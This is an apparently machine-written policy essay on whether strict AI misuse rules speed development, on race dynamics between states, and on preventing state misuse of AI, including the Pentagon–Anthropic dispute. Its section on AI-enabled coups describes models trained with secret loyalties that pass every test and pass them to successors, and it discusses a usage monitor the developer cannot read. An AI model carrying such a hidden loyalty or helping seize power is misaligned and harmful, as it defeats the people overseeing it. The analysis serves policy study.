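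Faster research can hurt defenders. Suppose defenders get a hacking capability five months before attackers, and organisations need three months to find flaws and install fixes, which leaves two months to spare. If faster progress halved that lead to two and a half months, many organisations would still be installing fixes when the attacks began.

The argument is stronger when a rival does not pause. If a developer stops for three months while a hostile state's laboratory continues, it gives up three months of its lead, and defenders who rely on it lose time too. This is a reason to avoid long one-sided halts, but not to go faster than before. Nobody has shown that concern for defence made a developer speed up its research.

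### Safeguards that clear the way for release

A developer may hold back a model because it fears misuse. If the developer builds good safeguards, or an official approves them, that reason for delay disappears and the model goes on sale. The model may still be misaligned, but no rule requires anyone to delay the release because of that risk.

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview but later put Fable 5 on general sale with stronger safeguards. The company chose the safeguards itself and needed no official approval, so the case shows that safeguards can bring a release forward, but not that regulation does. The safeguards also sped up the release only in comparison with never solving the misuse problem. Anthropic could have released the model earlier if it had ignored the problem.

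Strict misuse rules could speed up development indirectly by increasing trust. When six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety in September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "safety is how trust is earned", Basu reported. If customers and officials trust a model more, its developer can sell it more widely and use the revenue to fund more research. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

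Neglect of misalignment is a separate problem. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, describes a hypothetical safety researcher called Alice. A regulator will not approve her company's new model because it is worse at recognising people with facial tattoos. Alice is far more worried about the model's unexplored abilities, but her manager orders her to work only on getting approval. In this scenario, Congress passed the rules before the newest kind of AI existed, and nobody has updated them.

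The story is fiction, but it describes a real weakness in narrow rules. The American review covers only hacking, so a model could pass it and still behave in ways its developer did not intend. A government can reduce the problem by testing for both misuse and misalignment, and by letting testers investigate anything strange they find. That takes more staff and gives the developer more work before release.

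Companies might also avoid reviews altogether. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts that companies will describe a much more capable model as a small update to avoid paying for a new certification, and compares this to Boeing's 737 MAX 8. Relabeling the model this way would let a company release it about as fast as it would without the rule, but not faster unless the rule gave it some other advantage.

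### Who can afford to comply

A misuse review costs a developer roughly the same whether the model is large or small. If it costs $5 million, it adds 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion model but 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. Strict rules could therefore drive out small developers and leave more customers to the largest ones, which could use the extra profit to speed up their research.

1a3orn tells two stories about strict rules. In one, a small group wants computing power for a harmless experiment on how models work. The regulator refuses, although it approves huge training runs by leading AI companies and defence contractors, which know its staff and fit its forms. In the other, Congress requires a licence for models trained with computing power above a set threshold. This ends useful open-source work, so everyone has to buy from the biggest companies, whose profits double.

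Tabarrok offers real examples from energy. He says NEPA's procedural costs hurt Terraform Industries, a young company, much more than Shell. But they show large firms gaining an advantage, not a whole industry moving faster. A company that has lost its competitors has more money for research but less reason to hurry.

A government can avoid most of this effect by applying the rule only to the few most capable models, so that small developers do not have to pay for a review. The licence in 1a3orn's story would still give some protection against misuse, because it would keep dangerous weights from becoming public in that country. The gain would be small if foreign developers kept publishing similar weights.

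### The rush before a deadline

A developer that expects strict rules next year might release more this year. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn described a similar effect in energy and called it the "green paradox". If the owners of coal and oil expect tough climate policy, they may extract and sell more before it starts, which raises emissions in the meantime.

The evidence on the green paradox is mixed. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014) studied the years between the announcement of American acid rain limits and the date they took effect. Coal became cheaper, as Sinn's argument predicts, but power stations did not burn more of the dirtiest coal. Lemoine (2017), in contrast, found that the prospect of an American climate bill raised emissions before the Senate abandoned the bill in 2010.

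A mine owner can often sell more coal this year by digging faster. An AI developer cannot easily speed up research in the same way, because that takes more chips, more people or better ideas, and leading developers are already trying to go as fast as they can. But a developer can release a finished model sooner by cutting its testing short, so the rush is more likely to affect releases than research.

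Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after President Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews and almost eight weeks before agencies had to finish designing them. The company could have rushed the release, or it could have planned the date months earlier. A cluster of releases just before a rule took effect, followed by a gap, would be better evidence of rushing.

A government can limit the rush to release models before a rule starts by also covering models already on sale at that point. A developer would then gain nothing by releasing a week early. Developers would still be tempted to publish weights early, because published weights can't be recalled, so a government should give as little notice of a rule on publication as the law allows.

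### Work that moves abroad

In 1a3orn's most dramatic scenario, a film about killer AI frightens Congress into shutting down the leading companies and banning computers that link more than a handful of advanced chips. Researchers leave for India and Australia. One to four years later, AI is as advanced as it was before the ban, but it is being developed in more countries, including those least concerned with safety. 1a3orn does not consider this exact scenario very likely.

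Even in this scenario, strict misuse rules would first delay development by one to four years. They would speed it up overall only if American politicians then saw that they had fallen behind, dropped the rules and spent heavily enough to more than make up for the lost years.

No country has gone through that whole sequence. There is evidence for a milder effect, in which fear of delay weakens a rule before it starts. This probably happened when officials cut the planned American review from 90 days to 30. The shorter review allowed faster development than the original plan would have, but not faster than having no review.

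The threat of relocation also depends on what a rule covers. A ban on training in one country gives a developer a reason to train elsewhere, but a rule covering every model sold there gives it much less reason to move, because it would still have to comply to keep selling there. Moving would also mean finding new data centres and enough electricity. Individual researchers can leave more easily, and have more reason to if rules stop foreign staff from using the models they work on, as the export order of June 2026 briefly did at Anthropic.

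### A national project as a cause of the race

A government might decide that rules are too weak and set up its own project to build the most powerful AI. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such a project could start the race it was meant to win. They write about artificial superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly every mental task.

For the sake of argument, they accept the beliefs of those who support a race: that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. They argue that if the United States started such a project, China and Russia would have good reason to stop it before it was finished, even at some risk of war, because a system that could disable their nuclear weapons would threaten their existence. China and Russia might use cyberattacks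 or a limited strike on data centres.

Secrecy would not solve the problem. Rivals could keep up by spying on a secret project, and might attack if their spies couldn't get in. They could also see the new data centres and how much electricity they used. Rivals might hold back from attacking if they thought they could win the race themselves, but then the race would be so close that no one would have time for safety work.

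Katzke and Futerman give an example of how fear of a rival can outweigh caution. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, which they consider as bad as losing control. They will go ahead, because 10% is the smaller risk.

The two countries would still prefer a world in which neither built it. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does but to build if the other builds. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building no matter what the other does.

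Under the paper's illustrative scores, a country does better to hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to hold back too. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table appears to list these uneven results in reverse, so the scores here follow the paper's definition.) If *q* is the probability that the other country holds back, the expected score is 10*q* for holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) for building, so holding back is better when *q* is above 1/9. If mutual restraint scored 3 instead of 10, *q* would have to be above 1/2.

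Inspections don't have to be perfect when both sides see a race as disastrous. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be fairly easy to tell apart from ordinary AI work, since it would need the largest data centres. They admit this could change if developers learned to train such a system with less computing power or across many sites.

The argument is a serious warning against a race for AGI like the one the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024. It applies much less to a government that tests models or protects their weights. But a foreign intelligence service might struggle to tell whether a secure laboratory is preventing misuse or building weapons. A government that sets up a laboratory to prevent misuse should let outsiders see enough to know that this is its purpose.

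*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) extends this work, arguing that a race would also increase the chance that a crisis over Taiwan turned into a war. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium. All of these arguments are theoretical. The closest thing to a test in *The Manhattan Trap* is a war game in which players who fell behind regularly turned to military conflict.

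### Fewer teams but more hostility

A national project might leave fewer competitors but make them more hostile to one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a model for comparing these effects, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions. The fewer precautions the winner takes, the more likely a disaster is. "Enmity" measures how much a team dislikes losing, from 0 (it doesn't mind) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

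When the teams know one another's skill, the leader can afford to be careful only if it is well ahead. Its level of safety equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If skill varies between 0 and 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 67% | 83% |
| Two | 42% | 67% |

Merging five moderately hostile companies into two national projects would cut the risk from 67% to 42% if hostility stayed the same. If the two projects saw each other as mortal enemies, the risk would go back up to 67%. The percentages come from made-up inputs, so only the comparison is useful.

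Armstrong and colleagues also find that teams take more risks when they know how capable every team is. With two teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own or the other's skill, and 67% if both teams know both. This is a problem for Kokotajlo's proposal that developers report their capabilities to the public. A government could avoid some of the added risk by having developers report confidentially to a regulator, although the public would then have to trust the regulator.

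### When rules help and when they backfire

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models more directly what a rule could achieve. Two developers race through 100 rounds of work towards a prize worth 10,000 points. In each round they also share 4 points of income from selling AI products.

A safe developer spends 1 point a round on precautions. An unsafe developer spends nothing on them and works 1.5 times as fast, so it needs only about 67 rounds to finish. But it may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Each round also carries a 50% chance that someone discovers its unsafe methods, in which case it earns nothing that round.

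If both are safe, they share the prize. Each gets 5,000 points over 100 rounds, or 50 a round, plus 2 points of income minus 1 point for precautions, for a total of 51 a round. If both are unsafe, they finish sooner, so half the prize is worth 75 points a round, and 1.5 points of income brings the total to 76.5. A 60% risk of disaster reduces the expected payoff to 40% of that, or 30.6 points a round.

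The same method gives the other results, in points per round for one developer.

| What happens | 20% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are safe | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Both are unsafe | 61.2 | 30.6 | 7.7 |
| This developer is unsafe, its rival is safe | 121 | 60.5 | 15.1 |
| This developer is safe, its rival is unsafe | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

At a 60% risk, each developer does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. Each then gets 30.6 points instead of the 51 it would get if both were safe. Regulation that forces both to be safe therefore makes both better off.

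At a 20% risk, the same rule lowers their score from 61.2 to 51, because the danger is small and the delay does them more harm. At 90%, a developer prefers to work safely if it expects its rival to do so, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Han and colleagues find that, when developers copy whoever is most successful, they end up working safely without regulation once the risk is above about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, copying leads them to work unsafely even though they would all be better off working safely. With more than two developers, rules are needed over a wider range of risk.

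In every column, a rule that binds both developers lengthens the race from about 67 rounds to 100, so when such a rule backfires, it does so by delaying something useful. A rule that binds only one developer doesn't slow the race, because the other still finishes in about 67 rounds and takes the prize. This supports the worry about work moving abroad, but it doesn't show that strict rules speed up development.

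The model fixes the unsafe developer's speed in advance, so it could not have shown acceleration. It also counts only what developers gain and lose. Most victims of misuse would be other people, and including their losses would make rules worthwhile at lower levels of risk.

### What a review does to the pace

How much a review slows development depends largely on what the developer does during it. Suppose a company takes 84 days to develop each new model, and a government review takes 30 days.

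| Arrangement | Days between models | Extra wait for customers |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 84 | None |
| Work on the next model stops during the review | 114 | 30 days |
| Work on the next model continues during the review | 84 | 30 days |

If work stops, the company needs 114 days to make the progress it used to make in 84. To cancel the delay, it would have to make about 36% more progress in every 84 days of research (114 ÷ 84 ≈ 1.36). If it also wanted to keep releasing a model every 84 days, it would have only 54 days for research and would have to work about 56% faster.

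If work continues during the review, each model reaches customers 30 days late, but the next one is ready as soon as it would have been without the review. The American review works this way, because it doesn't stop a developer from training its next model or using the finished one to help its own researchers. A review that banned this internal use would slow research more, especially now that AI does a growing share of it.

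The illustration also shows why a rule's effect is easy to misread. Suppose AI tools double the speed of research, cutting the time per model from 84 days to 42, just as a 30-day review requirement takes effect. Even if all work stops during the review, new models appear every 72 days instead of every 84. An observer might conclude that the rule sped up development, although without it new models would have appeared every 42 days.

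This risk is more than hypothetical, because the American review began in the same year that METR reported faster progress at Anthropic. However, METR's estimate contains no evidence that government rules caused the faster progress.

### Evidence that rules slow things down

The direct evidence mostly suggests that strict misuse rules cause delays. The export order of June 2026 interrupted the use of two Anthropic models, but it is weak evidence of how such rules affect research, because Anthropic could keep developing models in the meantime.

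Tabarrok's examples also show rules slowing industries down. He blames NEPA for holding back high-speed rail and clean energy, and describes the nuclear power industry as "worse than stagnant". He uses these examples to show that regulation often slows the wrong things, but regulation didn't speed up the regulated industry in any of them. The exempt or military parts of an industry may progress faster than the rest, which is what he means by a relative speed-up.

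That relative effect deserves more attention than the stronger claim. If civilian developers wait a month for each review while security agencies get new models "without delay", the balance will shift from public to military uses even if overall progress slows. A government can prevent this by applying the same tests to the models it uses itself.

Nobody has tested the claim that strict misuse rules speed up development, because the United States, which has most of the leading developers, has not adopted such rules. The White House accord of September 2026 relies on companies to regulate themselves. It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions future laws only vaguely, according to Basu. On the day he announced it, President Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology.

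A government that adopts strict misuse rules can check whether they speed up development if it records the right data beforehand. Release dates are not enough, because a rule can delay or hasten releases without changing the research. Officials would need to know how fast developers' internal models were improving before the rule took effect, and to compare developers it covers with similar ones it does not. They should also record how much public money goes into building more capable models. If that spending jumps soon after the rule takes effect, and officials justify it by the same threat, there will be much better evidence than there is now for the critics' argument about the state as a sponsor of development.

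## Preventing misuse by the state itself

Every form of government participation gives some officials access that ordinary customers don't have. UK AISI and CAISI test models without safeguards, the NSA can examine a covered model up to 30 days before outside defenders get it, and a public laboratory would hold the weights. Officials need this access to do their jobs, but a thief, a disloyal colleague or a leader who gives an unlawful order could exploit it to use capabilities that a company's safeguards keep from everyone else.

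### EternalBlue and the anthrax letters

The NSA had a tool called EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It reportedly used the tool for more than five years, and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a fix on March 14, 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online.

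On May 12, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and demanding payment. It disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. On June 27, NotPetya used the same exploit to destroy data, first in Ukraine and then at companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

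Even a leading spy agency can lose a digital weapon and have no way to get it back, and leaked model weights could not be recovered either. But the leak does not account for all of the harm, since Microsoft had released a fix two months before WannaCry, and NotPetya also spread using stolen passwords and a second leaked exploit. EternalBlue also existed only because the NSA built it, whereas a company's model exists whether or not officials test it.

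The software flaws that testers find with a model may be a closer parallel than the model itself. An agency that spends its 30 days searching for flaws could end up holding hundreds that nobody has repaired, and the NSA would have a reason to keep some for spying. American agencies decide whether to disclose or keep such flaws under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. Officials designed the process before a model could find thousands of serious flaws within weeks.

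The second precedent involves a person with legitimate access. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory in Fort Detrick, Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

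The FBI had looked for the spores' mutations in more than 1,000 laboratory samples and traced the spores to a flask that Ivins kept. In February 2011 a committee of the National Academies found that the genetic results were consistent with this but did not prove it, because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. The FBI had not explored that possibility thoroughly. The committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. It did not judge whether Ivins was guilty, and the FBI's case also rested on other evidence, such as his unusual late hours in the laboratory.

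The FBI concluded that a scientist whom the government trusted to work on anthrax defense carried out the country's deadliest anthrax attack. If that conclusion is wrong, the case is much weaker evidence of the risk from insiders, although the spores still belonged to a strain that research laboratories kept.

Two cases cannot show how often such things happen, but simple arithmetic shows why the number of people with access matters. If each of *n* people has a chance *a* of leaking or misusing a model in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is:

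1 − (1 − a)^n

If one person in a thousand would misuse a frontier model, a rate invented here for illustration, the chance that a group with access includes at least one such person is about 5% for 50 people and 39% for 500. A government can therefore reduce the danger by giving fewer people access to the weights or to a model without safeguards.

### AI-enabled coups

Limiting access to a very small group creates a different danger, because that group might use the model to take power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider future systems that surpass the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to stage a coup with such systems, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

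*AI-enabled coups* describes three ways in which AI would make it easier to seize power. The first is that it would reduce the need for other people's help. Today, even dictators need soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the government. A president who orders troops to close the legislature fails if enough of them refuse. If autonomous weapons and AI administrators replaced those people and obeyed only the president, nobody would be left to refuse.

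AI models could also have secret loyalties. Someone who controls training could make a model serve one person while appearing neutral in every test. If the army then adopted the model, that person could use it against the government. If the model helped train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them.

The remaining mechanism is exclusive access. A small group whose model was much better than anyone else's could use it to plan a takeover, break into its opponents' systems and design new weapons before others had comparable tools to stop it.

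A single state-controlled project strengthens all three mechanisms. It removes rival developers whose models could expose a hidden loyalty or help resist an attack. Researchers who objected would have no competitor to join. The project also puts the most capable AI under a leader who already commands the army and police, and official secrecy means fewer people would notice a plot. For these reasons, Davidson and colleagues advise against centralising frontier development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

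The analysis forecasts a kind of coup that no one has attempted. It depends on AI being able to replace large numbers of people, including soldiers, which it could not do in 2026. One advantage of a single project is that a legislature would have only one place to inspect. But if that inspection failed, there would be no second developer to fall back on.

A state can also abuse AI without a coup. It could, for instance, monitor its critics under existing laws, a possibility that led to the clash between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

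### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had accepted terms from Anthropic that allowed offensive hacking and some intelligence work but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

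Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers did not anticipate what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law. An agency may lawfully hold scattered records about millions of people but lack the staff to read them all, and AI removes that obstacle. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

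Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the president and the American people should control the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, feared that Anthropic might change its model's behavior during a war. He cited questions an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that he did not object to that use of Claude.

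The Pentagon has a reasonable case. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that its supplier won't add conditions later. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer spoke in May of a "very real prospect of new red lines". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) likewise objected that a supplier of essential technology was reserving control over lawful military uses.

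The Pentagon could have met that need by choosing another supplier. Instead, on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

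Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal label on March 3. The dispute also led the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, to issue stop-work orders to the company.

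### Two courts and two answers

As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, Hegseth had relied on two separate laws, so the company sued in two courts.

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside the label under the first law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found no basis for thinking Anthropic would do that. Neither side disputed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the label, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She also confirmed that the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere.

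The second label remained in place after Lin's ruling, and Michael said Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that label two to one. The 2018 law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails, and the majority held that the person's motives do not matter. The judges accepted that Anthropic meant well, but the company shapes each new version of Claude in training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, adds that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

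Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law is aimed at deceptive acts and does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings are compatible on what counts as a supply chain risk, because the 2018 law defines it more broadly. They are much harder to reconcile on motive. Lin found that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

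On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two sides had not reached a settlement. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the same court has reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

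Even a complete victory for Anthropic would protect Americans less than it might appear. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon exist only in the contract. The company cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do. A monitor in the government version records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the monitor can't stop the model. If an official had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably not have found out.

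### Safeguards on the government's own use

Separating the people who test models from those who use them in operations would remove one conflict of interest, because a spy agency that finds a new flaw gains by keeping it secret, while a civilian tester gains by getting it fixed. Separation would also stop officials from using early testing access for spying. It would do little to prevent theft or stop a disloyal tester.

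Logging can catch individuals who misuse a system. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general listed 12 cases since 2003 in which people had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems. In one, a service member searched six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and an audit found the searches four days later. But someone has to read the logs in time. Access records showed Ivins's late nights in the laboratory, but investigators used them only after people had died.

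Logs could also settle part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. If the risk scores from the government version of Claude went to an inspector outside the chain of command, that person could detect mass surveillance without the company seeing any secrets. Michael feared that Anthropic could interrupt an operation, but this arrangement would give it no means to do so. For the most dangerous uses, such as running a model with no safeguards, the system could require two people from different agencies to approve each session.

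A leader who controls the inspectors can still ignore what they find. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. Legislators and the auditors who answer to them are harder to remove, and they can look for abuse that each agency considers lawful. But they work slowly and need to know what to ask for. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue to get records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

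Several independent developers guard against exclusive access and secret loyalties, but they restrain the state only if some of them are willing to refuse it. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Competition still helped Anthropic in one respect, because the Pentagon would have had a stronger reason to compel the company if there had been no alternative to Claude.

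A statute limiting use binds the state more firmly than a contract does. Congress could require a warrant before an agency uses AI to combine separate records into a profile of an American, and require a person to approve each lethal strike. "All lawful uses" would then exclude the worst abuses whichever company supplied the model, and elected politicians would have set the limits, as Hegseth said they should. Enforcing the statute would still require the logs, because violations could otherwise go undiscovered.

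Developers can also build limits into a model. Davidson and colleagues want models to refuse to help with a coup, which might work even when a leader controls the logs and the inspectors. But under the appeals court's reading of the 2018 law, such a refusal could count as a supply chain risk. The majority wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". If the ruling stands, Congress would need to protect suppliers whose models refuse clearly illegal orders.

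The table checks Executive Order 14409 against these safeguards.

| Safeguard | Most useful against | How the order's review measures up |
|---|---|---|
| Separate testers and users | Agencies that keep flaws secret for spying | Poorly, because the head of a spy agency decides which models are covered |
| Logged access | Individual officials and contractors | Unknown, because the framework is secret |
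| Legislative and audit oversight | Abuse that agencies consider lawful | Weakly, because little is public and CAISI stopped publishing |
| Several independent developers | Exclusive access and secret loyalties | Well, because companies remain separate and can decline to take part |
| Limits on state use | Surveillance and use against opponents | Poorly, because it examines models and not what officials do with them |

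The order does best on competition, mostly because it leaves the companies alone. Its most serious weakness is that the NSA could both identify the best hacking models and benefit from using them first. Congress could correct this without weakening the review. It could let a civilian body decide which models are covered and require the NSA to report every flaw it finds during the 30 days, with any exception going to a congressional committee.

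### Officials or executives

Keeping the state out would leave powerful models under the control of a few executives, whom voters cannot remove. Executives also control training, so they are better placed than any official to plant a secret loyalty in a model. Amodei used his control to protect Americans from surveillance, but another executive could use it to favour one political party or to withhold a model from a government he disliked.

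Companies have no army, police or courts. In a dispute with the government over terms of use in early 2026, the most Anthropic could do was refuse a contract. The government cut it off from federal customers within days and threatened its business with every military contractor. Neither side tried to seize power, but the dispute showed that the government had more leverage.

Which danger is greater depends partly on how far ahead the leading developer is. OpenAI soon matched Claude Mythos Preview on one of UK AISI's attack simulations, so at that point no executive had hacking abilities that everyone else lacked. An executive could have such an advantage if their company's internal models were a year ahead of its rivals'. Public releases would not reveal that lead, so independent testers would have to compare the companies' best internal models in confidence.

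The risk that a state will misuse AI depends partly on how many people its leader needs to carry out orders. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse unlawful orders, and every task that passes to AI removes some of that protection. This matters more for the state than for companies because the state has the weapons.

When several developers have similar capabilities, as they did in 2026, fear of powerful executives is a poor reason to merge the companies under one president. If a single company pulled far ahead, the case for intervention would become strong. A government could then put inspectors inside that company and require it to give courts, legislators and rival developers access to models comparable to its own, so that control did not pass from one small group to another.
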